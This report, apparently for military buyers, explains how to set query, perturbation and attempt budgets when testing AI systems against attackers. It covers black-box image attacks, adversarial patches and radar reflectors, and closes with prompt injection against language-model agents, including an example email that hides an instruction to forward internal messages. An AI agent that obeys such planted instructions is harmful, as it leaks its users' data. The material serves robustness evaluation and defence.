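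g = (1 ÷ 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here P is the score of the wanted class, x is the current image, uᵢ is the i-th random pattern, σ is the strength of the patterns and n is the number of patterns. The attacker moves the image a small step in the estimated direction, trims any change that exceeds the perturbation limit, and repeats. Each estimate uses 2n queries. With 25 patterns per estimate, a budget of 1,000 queries allows 20 steps.

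*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't estimate gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image and uses the model's scores to guide the search. On ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, the attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best comparable attack of the time.

The random-search attack also sometimes beat white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker knows more about the model. This happens because some defences make the model's gradients misleading without removing its errors. Attacks that follow the gradients then fail, while random search is unaffected because it doesn't use them. A white-box acceptance test should therefore include at least one attack that uses only the model's answers.

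### Learning from labels

Unlike an attacker who sees scores, one who sees only labels cannot tell whether a small change to the input has helped until the label switches. Labels are therefore informative only at the decision boundary, where a tiny change is enough to switch them.

Label attacks therefore tend to start from an image that the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original. The best-known example comes from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, and *Back in Black* (2021) sets out its steps:

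1. Add random noise to the original image until the label changes. The result is wrong but obviously altered.
2. Search between the noisy image and the original for the point where the label switches. Each query halves the remaining gap, so ten queries reduce it to about a thousandth.
3. At that point, use the labels of slightly varied images to estimate which way the boundary faces.
4. Step in that direction and return to the boundary, closer to the original than before. Repeat until the change is small enough or the queries run out.

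A label attacker thus has an image that fools the model almost from the start, and spends the queries making the change less conspicuous. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which compares 59 black-box attacks, therefore charts label attacks by how much the image still differs from the original after a given number of queries. To get a success rate from such a chart, one must first set the largest permitted change.

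Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score from labels. They added random noise to the current image many times and measured how often the model still gave the label the attacker wanted. If the model gives that label for 30 of 50 noisy copies, the substitute score is 60%, but obtaining it takes 50 queries, while a real score requires only one.

The tests of all three kinds of feedback used Inception-v3, an undefended classifier with 78% accuracy on ImageNet. The attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of its range. The tests used 1,000 images for the two kinds of score access and 100 for label access.

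| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per image | Time at one query per second | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | 3.2 hours | $28 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 14 hours | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 31 days | $6,480 |

The price is what one commercial image-recognition service charged at the time, and the times are calculated by simple arithmetic. Hiding the scores multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200 but reduced the success rate by only 9 percentage points. Without a tight limit on queries, hiding the scores mainly delays the attacker.

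These figures describe attacks from 2018. Later attacks that see only the predicted label need far fewer queries, but a gap remains between them and attacks that see the model's full scores. Suya and colleagues report that with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores almost always succeeded.

### How the success rate grows with the budget

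The Inception-v3 results show how far a query limit can move the success rate of a single model. A median of 11,550 queries means that about half the attacks needed more than that. A tester who stopped each attack at 11,550 queries would have reported a success rate of roughly 50%, whereas Ilyas and colleagues, who allowed up to a million, reported 99.2%. Under a contract with a 60% ceiling, the same model would pass the shorter test and fail the longer one. (An attack tuned for the smaller budget might have done somewhat better than 50%.)

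The success rate at the first query is much higher when any error counts as success. In tests by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack made Inception-v3 misclassify about 35% of images with its first query, when it had only added random noise and had received no answer from the model. Even a limit of one query would therefore not bring the success rate near zero. A report should give the rate at the first query so that readers can see how much the model's later answers contributed.

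Zheng and colleagues plotted the success rates of score attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, the classifier from the previous section. Nearly all the attacks eventually reached a high success rate, differing mainly in how quickly they did so. The fastest again combined queries with surrogate models.

The curve also depends on the images. Some resisted every attack or required a very large number of queries, apparently because they lay far from any decision boundary. Average query counts don't show this variation. If an attack needs 10 queries for each of nine images and 10,000 for the tenth, the average is 1,009, which is far from the count for any of the images. A buyer would learn more from success rates at several query budgets, such as 1, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

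### Defended models

Against adversarially trained models, the curve can be low and nearly flat. Djilani and colleagues ran Square Attack and SignFlip against several such models, with limits of 1,000 queries per image and changes of 4/255. The last three columns give attack success rates.

| Defended model | White-box | Scores, 1,000 queries | Labels, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
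| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

On every model, attackers who saw scores succeeded about four to five times as often as those who saw only labels, and attackers who had the weights succeeded two to three times as often as those who saw scores. If a requirement capped attack success at 10%, all four models would pass when tested against attackers who see only labels, but only two would pass against attackers who see scores.

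More queries did not help much in these experiments. The TREMBA attack uses surrogate models to learn which kinds of pattern tend to work, then searches among those patterns using the target's scores. With about 4,000 queries per image, it succeeded 89.6% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50 and 3.6% of the time against the defended one. Quadrupling the search raised the success rate against the defended model only to 5.2%.

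Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can be a highly effective baseline defence for systems that outsiders reach only through an online interface. Their evidence supports this for attackers limited to a few thousand queries. The evidence is weaker for attackers with millions of queries, because the Square Attack run in the table stopped at 1,000. White-box attacks found many more damaging changes within the same perturbation limit, and nobody has shown that an attacker who sees the model's scores and makes many queries could not find them.

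Some defences alter the queries or the answers instead of the model. Djilani and colleagues describe proposals to add random noise to incoming queries, or to adjust the reported scores to mislead an attacker while leaving the final label correct. Adjusted scores offer no protection against an attacker who uses only labels or has a copy of the underlying model. Djilani and colleagues also cite a study in which ordinary image preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective when the attacker ignored it. The researchers then designed attacks that took the preprocessing into account and easily overcame it.

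### What a query limit means in the field

A query limit is realistic only if something prevents the enemy from asking more questions, and that depends on how the system is deployed.

An enemy who never sees a model's output cannot use queries to attack it. For example, someone who paints a pattern on a truck does not learn how the drone's software classified it. This attacker can still spend time developing the attack on surrogate models. Suya and colleagues ran transfer attacks on DenseNet201, an undefended classifier, with changes of up to 16 parts in 255. One attack aimed at a specific wrong class succeeded less than 20% of the time after the customary 40 steps on the surrogates, but nearly 80% of the time when run for longer. It had fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped at that point would have missed most of the improvement.

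Assuming that the attacker sees no output can also be too optimistic. If a drone turns towards some vehicles and ignores others, an observer on the ground can infer the model's labels from its movements, though slowly and unreliably. Over a mission that lasts months, the observer could collect dozens of labels.

**An enemy with a copy of the model** may have unlimited queries. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor. The enclave keeps the weights encrypted, but the attacker can still feed in any number of images and read the answers. The same applies to a captured drone or a commercial product the enemy can buy, provided the device still works. With enough queries, the attacker can also train an imitation of the model and attack the imitation as a white box. The survey cites a method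 that needs at least 4 million queries to imitate models trained on CIFAR-10, the small images that RAND used. At 100 queries per second, 4 million queries take about 11 hours.

A cloud service can count queries, charge for them, slow them down and block users whose queries look like an attack. It can therefore enforce a query limit, but a limit per account restrains an enemy only if the enemy cannot open more accounts. The service also has to detect that thousands of slightly different pictures of the same truck are related.

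An attacker's query access can change while a system is in service. An enemy may be unable to query a drone's classifier until it shoots down a drone and recovers it intact. From then on, every drone running the same model faces an enemy with unlimited queries. A buyer who writes "no queries" into the threat model is therefore assuming that no working copy will be lost before the model is replaced.

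The unit of the query limit also matters. Researchers usually count queries per image, so a limit of 1,000 allows up to 5 million queries in a test on 5,000 images. An enemy who wants to print a single patch design for every vehicle can use the whole query budget on that design.

The phrase "query budget" has several meanings. Zheng and colleagues also use "query number budget" for transfer attacks, where it means the number of steps on the attacker's own surrogate model, with no responses from the target. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the budget of the BASES attack, they also added steps on the surrogates, and the attack's success rate against the defended ResNet-50 stayed below 3%. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the query budget as a measure of the resources an evaluation uses, and finds that larger budgets bring measured robustness closer to the best available estimate.

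A contract that says "up to 10,000 queries" must state whether the limit applies to the deployed system or only to the test. If it applies to the deployed system, the supplier is claiming that an enemy cannot make more than 10,000 queries, and the buyer should demand evidence, including an attempt to get past the limit. If it applies only to the test, it was chosen to limit the cost of testing. The measured success rate then shows only what 10,000 queries achieved, and an enemy with a captured copy of the system may do better.

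A buyer who expects to lose copies of the system can have the tester use the weights, which is usually quicker than running millions of queries. Djilani and colleagues found that models with better white-box results generally resisted black-box attacks better too. The exception was the model with the lowest white-box attack success rate, 25.5%, which combined a defended network with an undefended one. The black-box attack BASES succeeded against it 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.0% to 1.4% for four other strongly defended models, probably because its undefended half resembled the attacker's surrogates. A buyer comparing suppliers' models on white-box results alone would have ranked it first.

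## Limits on how much of the input an attacker may change

The perturbation budget, which is the amount an attacker may change the input, can by itself determine whether an attack succeeds. An attacker with the model's weights and unlimited queries can still fail if the budget is tiny, and a large budget can let an attacker succeed without either. Laboratory tests usually limit how much the pixel values may change, while field tests limit what the attacker can print, paint or place in the scene.

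### Limits on pixel values

A digital colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th value, the two most common measures of the whole change are:

maximum change (L∞): ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

Euclidean size (L2): ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each color value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value at once, and even a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

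An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes to all input values. Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, or change every value equally by only about 2.3/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the limit. An attack can therefore meet the L2 limit while exceeding a per-value limit of 8/255, or the reverse.

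### How accuracy falls as the limit grows

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, is the usual source for the state of the art. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and counts any wrong answer as an attacker success. The newest entries date from 2024. The first two rows below come from the leaderboard, and the third is calculated.

| Largest change to each value | Undefended model | Leading defended model |
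|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% correct | 93.68% correct |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 73.71% |
| 128/255 | 0.0% | 10% at most |

With a limit of 128/255, the attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. The classifier must then give them all the same answer, which is right for at most one of the ten classes. As the limit rises, every model's accuracy must fall to that level, and a defence can only make it fall more slowly. The leaderboard gives no figures between 8/255 and 128/255, so a buyer who reads "73.71%" cannot tell how the model would do at 12/255.

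The leader's figures correspond to an attack success rate of about 21%. A well-known defended model from 2018 was 87.14% accurate without an attack and 44.04% under attack, a success rate of about 49%. Part of the progress came from training data. The leading model's training set included 300 million extra synthetic images, 5,000 times the size of CIFAR-10, and a buyer with a few thousand pictures of enemy vehicles may struggle to do the same. Models are also less robust on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the leading model's accuracy falls from 75.22% without an attack to 42.66% under attack.

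Even at a fixed limit, a model's measured accuracy depends on the attack used. RobustBench's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but the benchmark ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The second-place model is 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% accurate under another attack.

### Strong under one measure, weak under another

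Developers usually train a defended model on attacks that stay within one limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* tested such models under other limits too, including L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes and so allows large changes to a few values. The table gives the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack.

| Attacks used in training | L∞ limit of 8/255 | L2 limit of 0.5 | L1 limit of 12 |
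|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| L2 | 29.6% | 70.3% | 26.2% |
| L1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| L∞, L2 and L1 | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| L0 (few pixels changed) | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

If a contract required 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, the first model would pass, though an attacker who made larger changes to fewer values would reduce its accuracy to 9.1%. The model trained on three kinds of attack at once had more even results but did much worse than the first under L∞. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the training attacks do not explain every gap in the table.

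The choice of measure can also hide large differences between suppliers' models. Two ImageNet models, both trained on L∞ attacks, had robust accuracies of 45.2% and 51.3% under an L∞ limit of 4/255, but 6.5% and 34.3% under an L2 limit of 3.0. A buyer who saw only the L∞ results might have thought the models similar enough to choose between them on price.

### Limits on patches and reflectors

A limit on a printed patch has several parts: its area, its position, its colours and the distance from which the camera sees it.

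Woo and Lee's aerial experiments show why area alone is not enough. They tested a sheet on a car's roof, three strips around the car, and two strips along its sides, and tried a random pattern in each layout as a control. The scores below are mean average precision in digital tests, and the areas are those of the printed versions.

| Layout | Printed area | Score with designed pattern | Score with random pattern |
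|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | None | 56.2% | Not applicable |
| Roof sheet | 1.0 m² | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Three strips | 1.9 m² | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Two strips | 1.3 m² | 10.9% | 39.7% |

The roof sheet was the smallest of the three but lowered the score most. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the designed patterns, but their scores support this only for the two side strips. On the roof, a random pattern accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. The detector's confidence fits their explanation better, falling by 73% with the designed roof pattern and 29% with the random one. An acceptance test needs a control patch of the same size, because otherwise the buyer cannot tell whether the detector is vulnerable to adversarial patterns or cannot recognise a car with its roof covered. The two weaknesses need different remedies, and an enemy can exploit the second without any knowledge of AI.

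A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, so Woo and Lee's design method penalised unprintable colours, as well as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. A tester who skips this step may design a patch that works only on a screen.

Viewing conditions changed the results as well. The printed roof sheet's 20% to 34% of normal confidence came from filming about 40 metres above a side street, where sun and shade made little difference. In a car park filmed from about 60 metres, confidence fell to 21% of normal in the shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in sunlight. The two sites differed in more than height, so distance may not be the cause. A contract can at least state how large the patch appears to the camera:

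pixels across the patch = width of the patch ÷ width of ground covered by one pixel

A sheet 1.2 metres wide spans 24 pixels if each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, but only four if each covers 30 centimetres. An image four pixels across cannot show much of a pattern, and RAND's patches probably lost detail in the same way above 100 feet.

For radar, the natural budget is the number of objects the attacker may place. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated corner reflectors with 30-centimetre sides on and around military vehicles such as the T-72 tank, and added their signals to real radar images from a 1990s collection. The attacker knew everything about the classifier but did not know the direction from which the radar would view the vehicle. Without an attack, the classifier was 99.6% accurate.

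| Reflectors | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 3, optimised | 40.7% |
| 4, optimised | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | 82.2% |
| 4, placed at random | 7.4% |

Each reflector gives a strong signal over only a quarter of a circle, so three leave gaps, four can cover every direction, and with eight at least two are always in view. The four random reflectors also faced four different directions, so coverage alone did not fool the classifier. The attacker had to work out where to put the reflectors and how to tilt them. If a contract allows "up to four reflectors" without specifying whether the tester may optimise their placement, the measured success rate could be 7% or 69%.

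These results are simulated, and Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a real radar flight. They had to assume how bright the reflectors would look, because the old images do not record absolute signal strength. They set the peak at half the brightness of the vehicles' brightest points. A dimmer reflector would presumably have had less effect, so the budget should cover the reflectors' size as well as their number.

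### Whether small pixel limits describe a real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that almost no real attackers face the standard laboratory limits. They looked for a real product or system whose attacker would have to ensure that a person could not tell the altered input from the original, and found none. Many attackers would prefer a less visible change but could still use a more visible one.

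Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers often justify limiting attackers to small changes by describing one who subtly alters a sign to make self-driving cars crash. Such an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works in any light. In another example, a pirate streaming a boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter. Viewers will put up with cropping and odd borders as long as they can follow the fight, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small.

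Gilmer and colleagues also object that the norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it counts as a large change under any of these norms. Robustness within the limit also may not extend beyond it. They took a model for reading handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3, and altered only the background, leaving the digits easy to read. The model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the model, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of how it worked.

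The main reply is that small limits were meant to make evaluation easy, not to describe an enemy. According to the same paper, the researchers who introduced the test intended it as a toy problem. To score an attack, a tester has to know the right answer for the altered picture. If the change is tiny, the right answer stays the same, so nobody has to label thousands of altered pictures by hand, and any laboratory can repeat the test. Ian Goodfellow, who was one of those researchers and is also an author of the critique, defends work on small changes in a note to the critique, describing it as basic research that may later help with security.

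Researchers hoped that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to realistic ones. Gilmer and colleagues found that they mostly had not, because the best defences were in effect trained to do well on the test itself. The 2026 figures in *Adversarial Frontiers* suggest that this is still largely true, since many models lose most of their robustness when only the measure changes.

Pixel limits are useful to a military buyer for testing, as their defenders argue, even though the critics are right that they describe real attackers poorly. Even the attacker who fits a pixel limit best, an intruder who alters image files and wants analysts to notice nothing, could change pixels by 12/255 instead of 8/255 if that worked better. But if Carlini and colleagues are right that a model which fails under pixel limits will almost certainly fail in the field, the buyer can use a cheap pixel test to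 reject a system without paying for a field trial. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of how a system will perform in the field, as the handwritten digits example shows.

### What an opponent can build, carry and hide

A realistic limit starts from what the opponent can do in practice. Woo and Lee's roof sheet was one square metre of paper weighing 160 grams, so neither weight nor materials would stop an enemy from using it. The size of the roof would limit its use, and wind and rain might too. The strips lie on the ground around the car, so they stay behind when it drives away. A requirement for detecting moving convoys could therefore reasonably leave the strips out, but one for detecting parked launchers would need to include them.

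Guo and colleagues describe the usual trade-off, in which stronger changes to an image succeed more often but are easier to see. The risk of being seen restrains the attacker only if a person looks at the image and would act on the change. In RAND's scenario, AI screens the data first, so an analyst may never open a frame in which the detector found nothing. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find radar images hard to interpret, which reduces the need for subtlety, although extra reflectors still take more work to deploy and are easier to spot on the ground.

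If the buyer does expect people to catch conspicuous patches, that expectation can be tested. Analysts could review images with and without patches of increasing size, at their normal working speed, and the limit could be the largest patch they usually miss. Speed matters because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for one.

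The attacker's choice of starting input needs a limit too. Laboratory tests give the attacker a randomly chosen image, but an enemy can choose which truck to send and where to park it. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack that changes nothing and relies on errors the model already makes. Even the top-ranked model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, and an enemy who learns which vehicles or backgrounds cause those errors does not need a patch. A budget of zero change is therefore a meaningful test case if the attacker may choose the scene.

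### One limit or several

*Adversarial Frontiers* recommends reporting robust accuracy as a curve over the size of the change. For pixel limits this need not mean a separate test for every point. The tester searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, then calculates:

robust accuracy at limit ε = (images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε) ÷ (all test images) × 100%

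Suppose the smallest successful changes for ten images, in 255ths, are 0, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 14, 20 and 31. The zero means the model got that image wrong without an attack. Robust accuracy is 80% at 4/255, 60% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. If the contract requires 50%, the model passes at 8/255 and fails at 16/255.

Curves for different models can cross. One of two ImageNet models in the study led by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255, but the other led at some larger limits. The study found no other crossing beyond the standard limit under L∞. Rankings were less stable under L2, where 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the limit varied. A buyer who compares two suppliers' models at only one limit may therefore pick the one that does worse against the enemy's actual patches or files.

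The curve can also save testing time. More attacks can lower the measured curve but never raise it, because they can only find smaller successful changes. The buyer can therefore reject a system as soon as a short test puts it below the required accuracy, but must run the full test before accepting one. The study's attacks all rely on gradients, so the full test should add one that does not, such as random search.

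The study also reduces each curve to a single figure based on the area under it, which is convenient for ranking systems but not for deciding whether to accept one. Two systems can have the same area even if one is more accurate under small changes and the other under large ones. The buyer needs to know the accuracy at the sizes of change the enemy is likely to use.

Patches and reflectors usually need a new design and a new trial for each size, so a full curve is expensive. Three or four sizes may be enough to show where performance collapses, as Lemeire and colleagues' results for three, four and eight reflectors do. If the budget allows only one size, the contract should give a reason tied to the enemy, rather than copy a value such as 8/255 from a leaderboard. For example, an engineer can check "one square metre, because that is the largest sheet that lies flat on the vehicle's roof",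 and the buyer can revise it when the enemy changes vehicles.

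## Repeated attempts and testing time for language models and agents

A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in material that a language model reads while doing a task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When a user asks an AI agent (a language model that can also take actions) to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to.

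An enemy can feed such text to a military system without breaking into a network, for example by publishing a web page or leaving a document to be captured. The number of possible targets is growing. According to the website Laetus in Praesens, Breaking Defense reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT would be available to 3 million military users on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

Perturbation budgets limit how far an enemy can alter an original image, so they don't apply to an email that the enemy writes from scratch to attack a language model. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same email can fail once and work the next time. A requirement therefore has to specify how many attempts the enemy gets, how many hours of skilled work go into the attack, and what the enemy knows about the safeguards around the model.

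### The chance of at least one success

The formula for an attempt budget follows from the chance that every attempt fails. If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and whatever remains is the chance of a breach:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 2% and k is 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. That chance is 18% after 10 attempts and 64% after 50. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) does the same calculation for p = 1% and gets about 1% after one attempt, 60% after 90 and 98% after 400. (A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.) Two honest evaluators could therefore report success rates of 1% and 98% for the same model if one allowed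 a single attempt and the other allowed 400.

A buyer can also use the formula to calculate the highest acceptable success rate per attempt. If the chance of a breach over 100 attempts must not exceed 10%, that rate is about 0.1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n exceeds roughly 3 ÷ p. A tester would therefore need about 2,850 attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that the model meets the limit.

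The number of attempts should be based on how the system will be used. If an agent reads 500 outside documents a day and the enemy plants one in every hundred, the enemy gets five attempts a day, or 150 in a month. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one breach in the month is about 14%.

Grading errors build up in the same way. If a grader wrongly records 1% of harmless responses as breaches, and its errors are independent, then 63% of the scenarios that were never breached will show at least one false breach after 100 attempts. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts on each web task and used a smaller Claude model as the grader. Anthropic acknowledged that this could produce false positives. Later versions of the test used a program to check whether the hostile instruction had taken effect. A contract with a large attempt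 budget should require either that kind of check or human review of every recorded success.

### Measured curves

Developers publish their test results in documents called system cards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, unlike other developers' cards, separates prompt-injection results by working environment.

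The table's figures come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026), its later cards, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some tests replayed a fixed set of attacks that the security company Gray Swan had collected from public competitions. Others used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which could refine its attacks over 200 attempts. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

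| Model and test | Could the attacker adapt? | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | No | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | No | 3.1% | Not given | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark, updated | No | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | 6% |
| Fable 5.1, newer benchmark, updated | No | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% |
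| Sonnet 4.5, coding | Yes | 17.7% | Not given | 70.0% at 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | Yes | 0.3% | Not given | 10.0% at 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Yes | 17.8% | Not given | 78.6% at 200 | Almost 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model, and the others are Anthropic's. The coding and computer-use rows exclude optional safeguards. With those safeguards on, the computer-use rates for Opus 4.6 fell to 9.7% for one attempt and 57.1% for 200.

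Every measured figure in the "most attempts" column is below the formula's prediction, and the gap tends to widen with more attempts. For Opus 4.5 on the fixed benchmark, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, fairly close to the measured 33.6%. After 100 attempts it predicts 99%, but the measured rate was 63%.

These rates also depend on what the benchmark includes and how it is graded. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% at 100 attempts for Opus 4.5 on the same company's benchmark. That figure covered only instructions hidden in outside material and was calculated after a correction to the grading. A contract that names a benchmark therefore needs to specify the version and which part counts.

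### Why attempts are not independent

Tasks differ in how easy they are to attack. Suppose an attacker breaches one of ten tasks on 20% of attempts and never breaches the other nine. The average success rate is 2%, so the formula predicts that about 87% of the tasks will be breached within 100 attempts, but only one in ten will be. If the attempts on each task are independent and the attacker doesn't improve, differences between tasks can only lower the curve relative to the formula's prediction.

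A test of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 came close to this extreme. Anthropic reports that Shade made 200 attempts on each of 14 computer-use scenarios and succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. All 15 successes came from one scenario, whereas about nine of the 14 would have had at least one breach if they had been equally vulnerable. The attack worked on 7.5% of attempts in that scenario, so anyone using the agent for that kind of task faces a risk about 14 times the overall rate.

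*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern. On any single problem, repeated attempts follow the formula. The average over many problems rises more slowly because the easy ones fall early and the hard ones remain. If S(k) is the average success rate after k attempts, the curve often looks like a power law:

−ln S(k) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. It would be convenient if a tester could run 100 attempts, fit a and b, and read off the result for 10,000. But one of the models in that study did not follow the power law, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that jailbreak success does not follow a clean one at all, because the curve depends on how success rates are spread across requests. A buyer who needs to know what happens at 10,000 attempts should be wary of a figure that a supplier has extrapolated from 100.

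An attacker who learns from failures can raise the chance of a breach above the formula's prediction. Suppose each of the first 50 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, then the attacker finds a weakness and each of the next 50 has a 5% chance. Using the initial rate, the formula predicts a 10% chance of a breach in 100 attempts, but the actual chance is 93%. To learn this way, the attacker needs some sign of whether an attempt worked, so the attempts also serve as queries, like those in attacks on image models. For example, an enemy who asked the agent to forward messages would know the attempt had worked when the messages arrived.

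Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. A system that blocks a sender after three suspicious emails may never process a fourth. This helps only if the system detects failed attempts and the attacker makes them one after another. An enemy can instead send the same email to a thousand inboxes at once. These attempts are far from independent, because copies of the same model receive the same text, so either almost none or a great many may succeed.

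### The same attempts with a better attacker

The number of attempts does not measure their quality. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had withstood all 200 of Shade's attempts in every computer-use scenario when the model used extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that this attacker succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of first attempts and breached 78.6% of the scenarios within 200 attempts. Opus 4.5 would have passed in November and failed in February under a contract that allowed breaches in no more than 5% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

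The 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar comparison on 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts per scenario, and the models used extended thinking. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| System | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
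|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with injection filter | 0.39%, 11 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. The filter, which inspects material before the model acts on it, cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt by about four-fifths. It did not reduce the number of scenarios breached, because an attack that works 18% of the time is almost certain to work at least once in 200 attempts. A supplier could truthfully advertise the lower success rate per attempt, but the number of scenarios breached would matter more to a commander whose agent must never leak information.

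The rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, because Anthropic runs a separate filter that passes it requests that look like cyber misuse. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the test with the earlier attacker and about 64% in the other, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in these coding tests came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly in the stronger test led to a breach. That is encouraging, but the filter had already diverted the requests that looked like misuse, so the rest may have been easier to resist.

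This safeguard against one kind of misuse had exposed users to another. Opus 5's figure on the coding test was 0.56% in the July card, whose tests did not include the older model's answers, and 2.68% in the later card. An acceptance test should therefore cover the whole system as delivered, including any model that can take over from the main one.

Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks from the newer Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. After Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, the figure was 4.8%. Anthropic also reports that models usually do worse on the benchmark if competitors had attacked them directly, because those attacks are better suited to them. It leaves such models out of its comparison. This is fair to the developers, but it means the published rates describe attackers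 who were not working on the model being tested.

Knowledge of the defence can matter as much as the quality of the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Attackers who knew how each defence worked and had large computing budgets succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The study increased knowledge and budget together, so a buyer cannot use it to estimate how much protection would remain against an enemy with only one of the two.

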